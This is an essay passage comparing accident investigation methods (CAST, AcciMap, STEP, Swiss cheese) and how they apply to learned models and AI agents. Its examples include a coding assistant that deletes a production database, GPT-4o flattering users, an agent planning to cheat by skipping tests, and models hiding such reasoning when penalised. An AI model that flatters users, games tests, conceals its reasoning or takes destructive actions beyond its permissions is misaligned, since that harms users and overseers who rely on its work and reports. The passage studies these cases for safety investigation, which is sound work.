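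Conflicts and gaps between controllers are easy to miss because each person involved can be doing their own job properly. Leveson describes a steel plant where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. One officer thought she was tracking only aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking his aircraft too.

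Controls that once worked can also become inadequate when something else changes. Engineers judged the safety of pacemakers on the assumption that the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant them in children, and the analysis no longer held. The invented bank had the same problem when its data supplier changed the code for seasonal businesses and nobody checked how the change would affect the credit model.

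### CAST and the health-risk score

*Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, Ecosyste.ms' summary of Leveson's handbook for the method, lists five steps in a CAST investigation. Investigators gather the basic information, draw the control structure, examine each component's part in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. They don't look for a root cause, and Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that there is no such thing.

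In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, apply all five steps to a clinical AI incident. In this case, incident 124 in the AI Incident Database, a health system used a machine learning model to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" program, which gave extra care to patients with complex needs. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model was scoring Black patients too low. Further work confirmed the disparity.

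**Basic information.** Walsh and Schulker record the loss as loss of life or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enroll high-risk patients in the program, and the constraint is that it must enroll them. They then list six events:

1. Health systems set up programs to treat patients with complex needs before they became more ill.
2. The programs were expensive, so only a limited number of patients could join.
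3. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need.
4. Hospitals used the model to give patients risk scores.
5. The program automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.
6. A later analysis found that Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

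Walsh and Schulker add that some groups use essential medical services less than they need to, so their insurance claims understate how ill they are. Because of the two cut-offs, this error changed how the program handled some patients. Suppose a patient's needs would put her at the 98th percentile, but her low past costs put her at the 90th. The program doesn't enroll her automatically, and her place depends on an evaluation. A patient who belongs at the 60th percentile but scores at the 50th doesn't get an evaluation.

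None of the six events is an injury to a particular person. The harm was spread over many patients who never received care they should have had, and no log would show when it happened. A method that works backwards from a harmful event is therefore awkward to start here, whereas CAST can start from the hazard. The constraint is rather loose, though. The program had too few places for every high-risk patient, and the constraint doesn't set an order of priority among them. It also doesn't require anyone to notice when the program passes over patients it should have enrolled.

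The control structure diagram has administrators and machine learning engineers at the top, the algorithm and the doctors below them, and the patients at the bottom. Administrators approve or reject the model, and engineers train it on past claims. The algorithm enrolls some patients itself and refers others to doctors, who can enroll or release them. Walsh and Schulker drew the boundary around the healthcare system, so the diagram includes no regulator or insurer. They also did not examine who set the program's budget. Leveson's general model goes up to the legislature, but CAST users must also decide where to stop.

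For each component, investigators record its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions it took, the context, and any flaws in its process model, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Walsh and Schulker use a shorter version.

The administrators were responsible for distributing medical resources effectively, but they approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need. They could not see how the model worked, and they received no information about how well it worked once it was in use. The engineers chose the substitute with limited awareness of the medical and social context and no better measure available. They also received no information about results. The algorithm predicted future claims rather than future needs, as they had trained it to do.

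The doctors were also responsible for getting patients with complex needs into the program, but they did not. The analysis gives three reasons: the model made some assignments automatically, the doctors trusted it, and their own assignments showed a similar bias.

Walsh and Schulker look for flaws in the whole control structure and question how much authority the algorithm had. It could instead have made a recommendation, shown doctors a score or a list of risk factors, or audited the doctors' own decisions. They warn that these arrangements would help only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias. They also find that doctors, administrators and engineers lacked feedback on the model once it was in use, and suggest tracking how many active chronic conditions the enrolled patients have. Administrators and doctors did not know how the model produced its scores, although they had knowledge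 that could have improved its design.

There are four recommendations. Developers should involve subject experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm. They should train it to predict something other than insurance costs, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions should be collected and published, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends for whole groups. Hospitals should also try other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the model. The advice to predict chronic conditions is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the engineers had no better measure available. The hospital would need to know whether the engineers overlooked an available measure or whether somebody would first have to collect the data.

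### What CAST added to the chain

The six events and the later findings cover some of the same ground, so it is possible to set them side by side.

| Subject | In the six events | What CAST added |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicted | Developers used future costs as a stand-in for need. | Engineers had limited awareness of the medical and social context and no feedback from use. |
| Approval | Hospitals used the model's scores. | Administrators approved a model that was a black box to them. |
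| Enrollment | The program applied the two cut-offs. | The algorithm had a lot of authority, and doctors trusted it and shared its bias. |
| Discovery | A later analysis found the disparity. | Nobody had feedback that would have revealed it sooner. |

The most important technical fact, that the model predicted costs, was already the third event in the chain. An investigator with only the chain could therefore have recommended predicting something else, which is probably the most valuable of the four recommendations. The other three are based on the CAST analysis and concern who reviews a model, who monitors its results and how much of the decision is automated. They would apply to the health system's next model as well as to this one.

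The comparison favors CAST, however, because the six events were only the first step of a CAST analysis, and nobody then tried to explain them with a chain-of-events method. Walsh and Schulker wrote both columns, and they worked from public documents. Asking why repeatedly might have reached some of the same factors. For example, three such questions cover two rows of the table. The scores understated the needs of Black patients because the model predicted costs. Engineers chose costs because they didn't know enough about how different groups use medical care. Nobody corrected them because the hospitals had no figures on how sick the enrolled patients were.

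The finding about the doctors is more likely to be a real gain from using CAST. No event in the list shows a doctor making a decision, so analysts who only kept asking why could easily have missed them. The control structure includes the doctors, so the analysts had to say what the doctors were responsible for and why they hadn't caught the problem. A hospital RCA team that included a doctor might have raised the same point. To settle the question, separate teams would have to analyze the same incident independently. Studies comparing CAST with RCA are better evidence than this one case.

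The reasons given for people's behavior also need checking. The claim that doctors trusted the model is plausible, but Walsh and Schulker do not report interviewing any doctors. A hospital should ask its own doctors before redesigning their work around this claim.

### Seven losses in a hundred incidents

Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, choosing cases in which AI played a meaningful role and somebody suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm. They sorted what happened into 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, often because the system did not keep a minimum distance from something, but medical decision support caused some too. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, mostly where AI supported decisions in courts, workplaces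 and social services. The usual hazards in those settings were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

The review concludes that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them and the remedies may be. If so, a hospital can investigate an AI incident without first drawing up a new list of losses and hazards. The review is weaker as evidence for CAST. Naming losses and hazards is part of the method's first step, and doing so for 100 incidents doesn't show that the remaining steps would find their causes. The counts also cover only incidents that reached the database, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

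### The case for looking at controls

The five whys allow only one answer to each question, and Leveson gives an example of the problem this can cause. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. "R" was the computer's code for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot made the wrong entry. For example, the captain didn't have the other pilot verify the entry, the printed chart labelled Rozo "R" while the computer did not, and no international standard covered flight computer databases. Each one fully explains the sequence, so an investigator who picks one will blame whoever that explanation implicates. A STAMP analysis kept all seven and placed them at the levels of the control structure where they operated.

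The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how the method treats human error. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen reaction produced gas. A protection system then closed a valve to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas in the reactor. The reactor burst even though the safety devices had worked as designed.

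The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms. An investigator could easily have stopped there. But the operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a startup, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly because nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone at the plant also believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. This was true of the catalyst used in the original tests, but its composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again, even though the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites.

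Higher up, operators without the necessary experience had written the startup instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Government inspectors mainly checked each year that the company had the right procedures on paper. Leveson argues for pursuing causes at this level because they affect far more than one accident. A particular chemical reaction may never recur, but a company that fails to retest after a change will be at risk again whenever something else changes.

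Most of these facts came from the Dutch Safety Board's report. Leveson says that the board wrote it from a failure point of view but did an excellent job of looking further. Good investigators can evidently find such causes without STAMP. Her analysis adds to the report by placing each fact in the structure, which makes the questions the board left open easier to see.

For AI, the strongest argument for asking which controls were inadequate is that harmful systems often meet their makers' own standards. The health-risk model predicted insurance claims, as its developers intended. An investigator looking for a broken component might well have found the code, the data feed and the servers all in order. An investigator who asks whether the program reliably enrolled the sickest patients would find the problem even if every part worked.

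Leveson and Thomas also call the chain of events "a subset of STAMP" and conclude that tools built on STAMP can include all the results of the older techniques. They are right in one sense. CAST begins with a list of events and accepts broken components as causes, so a CAST report can include everything that an event chain contains.

A team using CAST may miss things that a team tracing events would find. If it spends most of its limited time on the control structure, it may build a poorer timeline. The six events in the health-risk case have no dates. The analysis of that case also does not show which combinations of failures were enough to cause the harm, as a fault tree would. Walsh and Schulker do not say which of their repairs would have worked by itself. Better feedback alone, for example, would have revealed the under-enrollment without ending it, because the prediction target would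 have stayed the same.

Because the model behind CAST defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, every CAST investigation will find inadequate control. It is also easy, after any accident, to think of a check that would have caught it. A missing control should therefore have to pass the same counterfactual test as an event. For example, the hospital did not receive a monthly count of chronic conditions among enrolled patients. If nobody would have compared the figures by race, or nobody would have had the authority to change the model, the missing count explains less of the accident than it seems to.

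### What CAST costs

CAST requires a lot of writing. The Ecosyste.ms summary lists five things for investigators to record about each component: its contribution to the accident, its mental model, its flaws, its context and any open questions. A structure with ten components would need fifty entries before the team gets to system-wide matters such as culture and economics. Walsh and Schulker kept their analysis short by examining four controllers and recording less about each. Leveson could print only parts of the Moerdijk analysis in her 2026 paper.

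Advocates have encouraging figures on time, but these are for STPA. Thomas and colleagues report that engineers at Google found seven critical flaws in 26 engineer-hours, in a design that was about to ship. Leveson cites a study of a fertilizer plant in which the STPA team had less than half the people and less than half the time of a team using an older hazard analysis method. Neither figure includes time spent interviewing people after an accident, reconciling their accounts or waiting for a supplier to reply.

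Investigators also need training. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* describes seven enhancements, including templates and training, intended to make novices more efficient and consistent. A hospital safety team then learned the method and used it on an incident. The team identified unsafe decisions by the department's management and the reasons behind them, as well as the unsafe actions of frontline staff. This is encouraging for beginners, but they had help that a hospital starting with only the handbook would lack.

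Access to management may be the hardest thing to get. The Moerdijk report doesn't explain why the plant's control system gave operators so little help during startup. Leveson thinks investigators who saw the accident as a control problem could have asked the designers, but by the time of her own analysis, some of the reasons had to be guessed. The Ecosyste.ms summary advises winning support from top management and making the investigators independent of the managers whose group had the accident. Some organisations will not agree to that, especially when senior managers expect to appear in the findings.

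To investigate the deleted production database with CAST, the company would have to look beyond its own logs. It would need to ask who decided to give the coding assistant an engineer's full permissions, who accepted a nine-day gap between backups, and what the AI developer assumed about customers' safeguards. The developer might decline to answer, but the company could still draw the control structure from what it knows, provided it marks which reasons for decisions are guesses.

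## Methods that combine events with organisational levels

An investigator can both trace events and examine controls. In team notes from an exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), Tanja Heinimaa of Tukes, the Finnish chemical safety authority, argued for mixing methods. She would settle the scope and aim of an investigation before choosing a method. She wrote that a fault tree can be very good for a technical question, but that nobody should use one on organisational factors. An investigator who only wants to understand one point doesn't need a complete method. On this view, the company that lost its production database could use a timeline to find out which permissions gave the coding assistant access, and a broader method to examine why the company grants such permissions.

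### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason's Swiss cheese model, the most popular accident model, tries to connect frontline events with the organisation behind them. Each slice of cheese is a layer of defence, such as a checklist, a training program or a management decision. The holes are weaknesses that open, close and move as the organisation changes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Holes close to the accident are active failures and those further back are latent conditions, similar to the active and latent errors that hospital reviews look for.

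The practical lesson of the model is to repair latent conditions first, because a single latent condition can cause several different active failures. Wong and Pawlicki, writing for radiotherapy departments, give the example of poor training, which can lead one person to position a patient wrongly and another to mark the wrong anatomy on a scan.

Adding slices helps less than the picture suggests. Wong and Pawlicki point out that when a second check catches an error, staff rarely notice that the first has stopped working. Two checks can also fail for the same reason. If a busy clinic has a second physicist review every treatment plan, both physicists may be rushed and miss the same item. The invented bank would have this problem if it asked a second loan officer to review each refusal and paid both officers per file closed.

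Critics regard the Swiss Cheese Model as a chain-of-events model. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) describes the dispute. The familiar diagram shows an arrow passing through one slice after another, which looks like a sequence and leaves out how the parts of a system affect each other. Other critics complain that the model doesn't explain how the holes line up. Critics also object that investigators who apply it too literally can attribute an accident entirely to senior management and overlook what happened on the front line.

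Reason and his colleagues replied that they had meant a conjunction of factors from different levels of a system, that the order of the slices does not represent an order in time, and that they never intended the model as a detailed method of analysis. Later versions of the model allow for accidents without any active failure.

This answers the complaint about the theory. Underwood and Waterson also examined what a method built on the model leads investigators to ask, using the version that the ATSB, Australia's transport investigator, uses. It sorts factors into five levels: occurrence events, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. They applied it to a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg, in England, in 2007. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, which had been falling apart for weeks. A local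 manager had forgotten to inspect them, which is an individual action. He had combined two inspections because of restricted track access and a staff shortage, both local conditions. The review meeting the next day, a risk control, did not reveal the missed inspection. The rail company's approach to managing maintenance, an organisational influence, contributed to many of the weak controls.

Underwood and Waterson conclude that the Swiss cheese model can still support systems thinking, by which they mean studying a system as a whole, including the relationships between its parts. They concede that the ATSB's chart doesn't show that feedback to managers was missing or the circumstances in which managers made their decisions, but argue that the model doesn't prevent investigators from examining these things. This is a weak defence, because a model can allow such an inquiry without prompting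 it, and they accept that investigators without explicit instructions may fail to collect some of this information. They also worked from a finished report, for which investigators had already examined the company's management and its regulator. Their analysis therefore shows that the model can include organisational facts, but not that investigators using it would have looked for them.

### AcciMap

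Rasmussen designed AcciMap to make investigators look for causes higher up, in organisations and government. He had noticed that people keep finding ways to save effort and organisations keep finding ways to save money. Each saving makes sense locally, but together they move the system towards the limit of safe performance, until an ordinary variation in somebody's work sets off an accident. No single department can see this happening, so AcciMap puts contributory factors from every level, from equipment up to government, in one diagram and links them with arrows.

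HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from the oil and gas industry, explains how to build an AcciMap. The investigator fills the bottom rows with the immediate causes, which can come from a five whys or a logic tree, then looks for factors higher up that contributed to each cause and draws lines to connect them. Each line has to pass the counterfactual test, and the two factors it connects should need no other factor between them. Every chain must extend at least to the organisation, so the investigator cannot stop at the technician or the nurse. HPOG also asks investigators to word each factor so that it is clear what went wrong, such as "inadequate training" instead of "training", and to keep individuals out of the upper rows.

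The table sketches an AcciMap for the invented bank, whose credit model rejected creditworthy applicants after a data supplier changed its code for seasonal businesses. It shows one factor on each of Rasmussen's six levels, though a real map would have many more. The factors on the top two levels are new additions to the invented case.

| Level | Factor | What it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Parliament cuts the financial supervisor's budget. | How often the supervisor inspects credit models |
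| Regulators and associations | The supervisor inspects a credit model when a bank adopts it, but not when its data change. | The bank's rules for testing |
| Company management | The bank pays loan officers by the number of files they close. | Whether officers overrule the model |
| Technical and operational management | The model team has no procedure for testing changes in the data it buys. | Whether the new code reaches the live model unnoticed |
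| Processes and people's actions | Loan officers let the model's refusals stand. | Which applicants get loans |
| Equipment and surroundings | The model treats the new code as missing income. | Which applicants the model refuses |

Two causal paths lead to the harm, one through untested data and the other through the way the bank pays its staff. If the bank fixed only the data, its loan officers would be just as unlikely to catch the model's next mistake.

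The top line in the map is the weakest. If the supervisor would not have inspected data changes even with a larger budget, the budget cut fails HPOG's test and has to be removed. Analysts may be tempted to guess like this at the upper levels because an empty row looks unfinished. Underwood and Waterson rightly left the government row of their Grayrigg map empty because the official report contained nothing to put there. They also found it hard to decide which level some management decisions belonged on, and other analysts may well place them differently. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examined how consistently people apply AcciMap and CAST.

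AcciMap and CAST can look alike because both extend from the equipment to the government. An AcciMap shows what influenced what, while in CAST the investigator records what each controller was responsible for, what it believed and what feedback it received. At the bank, customer complaints never reached the people running the model. Someone drawing an AcciMap could add a box for those complaints, but only if they thought of it. CAST requires the investigator to draw the feedback that the model team received from applicants, so they would notice that the team received none.

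HPOG's rule that every arrow must point down towards the outcome adds to the difference. Wong and Pawlicki describe a loop in which frontline staff make an error partly because a procedure is flawed, and the procedure is flawed partly because staff had not reported earlier problems. An AcciMap that follows the rule can show the procedure leading to the error, but to include the failure to report, the analyst has to move it up a level and call it something like "inadequate reporting system".

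Leveson also objects, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, that Rasmussen's model covers the operation of a system and treats its engineering and manufacture only as inputs. This matters when a company buys its AI from somebody else, because the six levels above have no obvious place for the developers who decided what the credit model should do with an unfamiliar code. Analysts can add levels, as some AcciMap users recommend, but only if they notice that one is missing.

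Rasmussen's approach includes two companion diagrams that fill part of the gap. An ActorMap identifies who made the relevant decisions, and an InfoFlowMap shows how those people communicated. Underwood and Waterson think that using both diagrams with AcciMap would take about as long as their STAMP analysis, which took roughly twice as long as AcciMap alone. Whether this is worth the time depends partly on who is investigating. Practitioners face commercial and legal pressure to answer early, and their findings can arrive too late to be useful. A consultant may also hesitate to try an unfamiliar method in front of a client. Researchers have more time, and Underwood and Waterson suggest that STAMP may suit them better.

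Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), a framework for health care, in 2006. It describes care as a work system made up of people, their tasks, their tools and technology, the organisation and the physical surroundings, which together affect how staff work and so what happens to patients. On the sepsis ward, an investigator would look at the nurse's workload of eleven patients, the green marker on the screen, the decision to end the manual rounds, and whether she could see the screen from where she was working. SEIPS helps investigators check that they haven't overlooked any part of the work system. It doesn't give the order of events or test whether one factor led to another, so they need another method for that.

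### A timeline first, then the organisation

Heinimaa proposed starting with a light version of STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting) and then using AcciMap to look for underlying factors. STEP dates from 1987, and Ghasemi, Zarei and Yazdi (2024), in *Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP) method*, describe it as a response to the shortcomings of earlier methods. The investigator gives each actor (machines included) a separate row, plots that actor's actions in chronological order and marks the safety problems.

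The separate rows of a STEP diagram make it easier to see what was happening at the same moment. For the night on the sepsis ward, the diagram might have one row each for the laboratory results feed, the program, the nurse and the on-call doctor. The feed stalls, and the program keeps showing the woman in green while the nurse is with other patients. The doctor's row stays empty all night. An ordinary list of events could easily leave that out, because nothing happened, but an investigator who sees the empty row has a reason to ask who should have been there.

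STEP and AcciMap compensate for each other's weaknesses. STEP is good at showing which facts are missing, but it doesn't examine the organisation beyond the actors' own actions. Frank Verschueren, who drew the AcciMap for the same team as Heinimaa, found it little help with the sequence of events. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's training material, *Causal Analysis Investigator Seminar*, British rail investigators also work in two stages, first plotting the sequence with STEP and then analysing each unsafe act and each failed defence.

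*Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes a Joint Research Centre exercise in which volunteer teams analysed past industrial accidents in three phases, covering the chronology, the direct causes and the underlying causes. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop* (Wood, 2019) summarises the experience of one team, which studied the 2005 explosions at Buncefield, an English oil depot. The team started with STEP. For the direct causes it used AcciMap and Tripod Beta, a method that looks at which barriers failed and why. Tripod Beta worked well for management failures on the site but became awkward when a long series of failures led beyond the site. The team then used CAST, which clearly showed communication breakdowns within and between organisations. CAST also seemed easy to use, because the team already had a detailed analysis of the barriers.

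A combination can therefore include CAST as well as AcciMap. However, the Buncefield result comes from three people judging their own work. The team rated STEP as taking days and AcciMap as taking weeks. Only six of the original eleven teams completed the exercise.

Leveson, who wrote the CAST analysis for Heinimaa's team, disagreed that investigators should pick a method to fit their scope and aim. She replied that CAST produces a very complete analysis and had given much more useful information than other methods in dozens of earlier evaluations. Two of her teammates asked for proof of these claims.

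Her complaint that event chains leave too much out also supports a more specific objection to starting with a timeline. By the time a team has drawn a STEP diagram, it has decided who counts as an actor and when the accident begins, and it will probably interview the people on the diagram. The team's notes list as an advantage that STEP helps limit a review by fixing where the accident begins and ends, but a systems theorist would see that limit as the danger of the method.

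If the bank's investigators begin their timeline on the day the supplier changed its code, it will omit the decision, made years earlier, to pay loan officers by the file. An AcciMap drawn afterwards has a row for that decision, but by then the interviews may be over and the manager who made it may have left. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis has similar gaps, where she could only list the questions that CAST would have prompted.

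Those gaps don't show that a timeline caused the problem, since any investigation can leave questions unasked. STEP's users also revise the diagram as they learn more, so the first version needn't determine the scope. CAST needs events too. In the procedure Underwood and Waterson followed, the investigator draws the control structure just before listing the events, but may change the order.

Investigators of a software failure have good reason to start with events, because a company may delete its logs within weeks, while its pay policy will still be on file a year later. But saving the logs doesn't determine the scope of the investigation. A team could save them on the first day, sketch who was supposed to control the hazard, and use that sketch to decide whom to interview before working out the detailed timeline.

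## Whether the methods work for learned models and agents

People had written every line of the code that flooded the market with orders at Knight Capital, so its engineers could read the program to find out why the router kept sending orders. Investigators have no such code to read for a learned model, because its developers choose the data, the training method and the goal but don't write a rule for each thing the model will do.

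Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that older hazard analysis methods worked well on systems that were mostly deterministic, did not learn, and had programmed objectives. A system that contains AI may meet none of these conditions. Accident investigators face the same problem, though it hampers event-chain analysis and control diagrams in different ways.

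### Chains that end at the model

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. An investigator can trace the causes further, because the company's records should show who made the change and who could have reviewed it.

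OpenAI had a harder case a few weeks earlier. After it updated GPT-4o on April 25, the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the flattery. Ezell and colleagues observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Testing the explanation thoroughly would mean retraining the model with different changes left out, and three changes alone allow eight combinations.

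The chain of events for GPT-4o can be traced clearly back to the update, but it ends at something like "training made the model flatter people". A company can act on that finding by withdrawing the update, even without understanding it. But the finding does little to help prevent a repeat, because nobody knows which change to avoid. A fault tree has the same gap if its lowest box is labelled "model gives wrong answer". An explanation such as "biased training data" may well be right, but it is a guess until somebody tests it.

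### The model as a controller

An investigator can draw a learned model as one controller among several in a control structure, and then examine the other controllers. The learned model's process model, meaning its representation of the system it controls, is harder to examine because it has no variable labeled "which database is this?". The coding assistant that deleted the production database may have mistaken it for the test database, or it may have distinguished the two and deleted production anyway. Clearer database names would help only in the first case.

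The same model can also appear twice in the diagram. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI can be both a controller and something that others control. The invented bank's credit model controls who gets a loan, while the model team controls the credit model by testing and retraining it, so an investigator has to examine both loops.

The main argument for using STAMP anyway is that investigators can answer most of its questions without seeing inside the model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that people should expect AI models to fail and should closely examine the safeguards around them. One of its examples is the 2016 Florida crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. The car did not brake when a truck crossed the highway. Tesla initially said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer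 against a bright sky.

The US National Transportation Safety Board looked further and found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that its design let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe turns these findings into constraints. Tesla could either make the vision system detect foreseeable scenes such as a crossing truck, or confine Autopilot to roads where a vision error could not create a hazard. These conclusions don't depend on knowing how the vision system represented a white trailer. However, the board reached its findings without STAMP, as the Dutch Safety Board did in its Moerdijk investigation.

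Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. He finds that the system used illegitimate inputs, did not account for how its decisions affected families, and had no safeguards to stop a wrong accusation. An investigator could establish this from the system's inputs, its rules of use and the families' accounts.

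Barrett and colleagues add that STAMP already copes with opaque controllers, because it was made for systems that include people. An investigator can't observe a nurse's process model directly either. This is a good reply, but the investigator can interview the nurse and ask her colleagues whether her account is plausible. For many AI agents, the nearest equivalent to an interview is the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. During one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. They also cite research in which strong penalties for thinking about cheating led models to hide the behavior.

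*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA, the STAMP method for finding hazards in advance, to three very different kinds of AI system. A Dutch team was building a linear model to warn of sepsis in premature babies. A Canadian team was building a system that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give each diabetic patient. The third case covered text-to-image programs, which some artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA applied to all three but needed adapting, by different amounts, to the models' opacity, autonomy and complicated outputs. Harm was also harder to define than for an aircraft, where everyone agrees that a crash is unsafe.

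This is useful evidence that people can carry out the analysis, but weaker evidence about investigating accidents, because none of the three studies started from an accident. Rismani and colleagues also chose cases partly because they could work closely with the people building the systems. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. A hospital investigating a product it bought may never meet the developers.

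Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger to argue that AI safety depends on organisations as much as on models. They consider STAMP promising but leave open whether its usefulness carries over to AI. They ask whether its tools must change for systems specified by examples instead of instructions. They also ask whether the vocabulary of safety engineering would oversimplify social and ethical harms that people outside engineering describe in richer terms.

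Kroll and colleagues also think that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume the system is safe once the analysis is complete. But any analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts drew. The invented hospital could produce a thorough control diagram, carry out every recommendation and feel reassured, even though the diagram left out the company that supplies the laboratory feed. A year without accidents would be little evidence that no hazards remained. Learned models make the problem worse because a developer can update the model without changing anything visible on the ward, which leaves the diagram out of date.

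### Running the incident again

Investigators can put a model back in the same situation and see what it does, which they cannot do with a human operator. In a replay, they run the model on the recorded inputs, then run it again with one input, one line of the prompt or the model version changed. This lets them carry out the counterfactual test instead of imagining its result.

Suppose the company that lost its production database makes copies of both databases and fills them with invented data. It gives the assistant the engineer's original request 200 times and counts how often the assistant proposes to delete the production copy. It then repeats the test after giving the production copy a clearly different name, and again with the old names but with credentials that open only the test copy.

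| What the company changed | Runs | Proposed to delete production | Could have carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 30 (15%) | 30 |
| The name of the production database | 200 | 6 (3%) | 6 |
| The assistant's credentials | 200 | 28 (14%) | 0 |

Renaming the database cut the rate by 12 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for that drop is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.055,

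or between 6.5 and 17.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The narrower credentials hardly affected what the assistant proposed, but they made the deletion impossible. The similar names made the mistake more likely, and the broad credentials allowed the mistake to do harm.

An engineer who reruns the request only a few times could easily clear the assistant by mistake. With a failure rate of 15%, a single rerun would usually go well, and ten reruns would all go well about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

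Even 200 runs don't settle whether the real deletion depended on the similar names. If the new name never leads to a deletion that the old one would have avoided, then 12 of every 15 deletions, or 80%, depend on the similar names. The real deletion was probably one of those, but it may have been one of the other 20%. The similar names still count as a cause under Lewis's looser definition, which requires only that the harm would have been much less likely without them. The test also leaves out the engineer who approved the deletion, because the company can't rerun her decision 200 times.

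Changing one thing at a time misses causes that back each other up, as the disabled paging and the empty on-call post did in the sepsis case. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to score them. Their system, which is for groups of AI agents and robots, searches for the smallest set of events *X* whose removal would have averted the harm, if necessary while holding another set *W* as it actually was. Each event in *X* gets the score

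1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where the bars mean the number of events in the set. On this scheme the stalled laboratory feed scores 1, because the harm would not have happened without it. The disabled paging and the empty post score ½ each, because the hospital would have had to fix both. The scores are not shares of blame and need not add up to one. Du and Chen's system then replays each proposed cause and drops any that fails, so its typical error should be to miss a cause and not to accuse the wrong party.

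### What defeats a replay

Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Engineers can fix the random seed, the number that determines those choices, but that doesn't guarantee the same answer. According to Du and Chen, a replay is exact only if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its tools and its surroundings are fixed and the server handles one request at a time. A server that processes several requests together adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the output. Customers who use a model on its developer's servers can't control any of this. They have to rely on repeated runs, and Du and Chen recommend that they also report how closely each replay followed the originally recorded actions.

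More runs don't help if the developer has changed the model in the meantime. Suppose the company waits a month and the assistant now runs on a newer version, which proposes the deletion twice in 200 runs with the old names and once with the new. The investigators might conclude that the names hardly mattered, even though they haven't tested the model involved in the accident.

Lost context causes a similar problem. Half an hour before the deletion, the assistant might have opened a file of notes that referred to the production database as "the old one". A replay that starts from the engineer's request leaves out the notes, and the assistant may then behave perfectly. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, partly because a log of the agent's own actions may not include this kind of context.

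Some changes are also hard to interpret. To test whether the bank's model discriminates, an investigator might change only an applicant's recorded ethnicity. Dobbe cites critics who object that such characteristics together make up a social category and have no order in time, so they don't form a chain of causes. The altered record, with the same address, school and job, may describe an applicant unlike anyone who applies to the bank. The replay still shows whether the model reacts to that field, but not how the bank would have treated the same person had she belonged to another group.

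If investigators cannot replay a failure, they can give the log to another language model and ask what went wrong. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of failures in groups of AI agents on which the best such methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but investigators would still need to test their answers.

### Two frameworks made for AI

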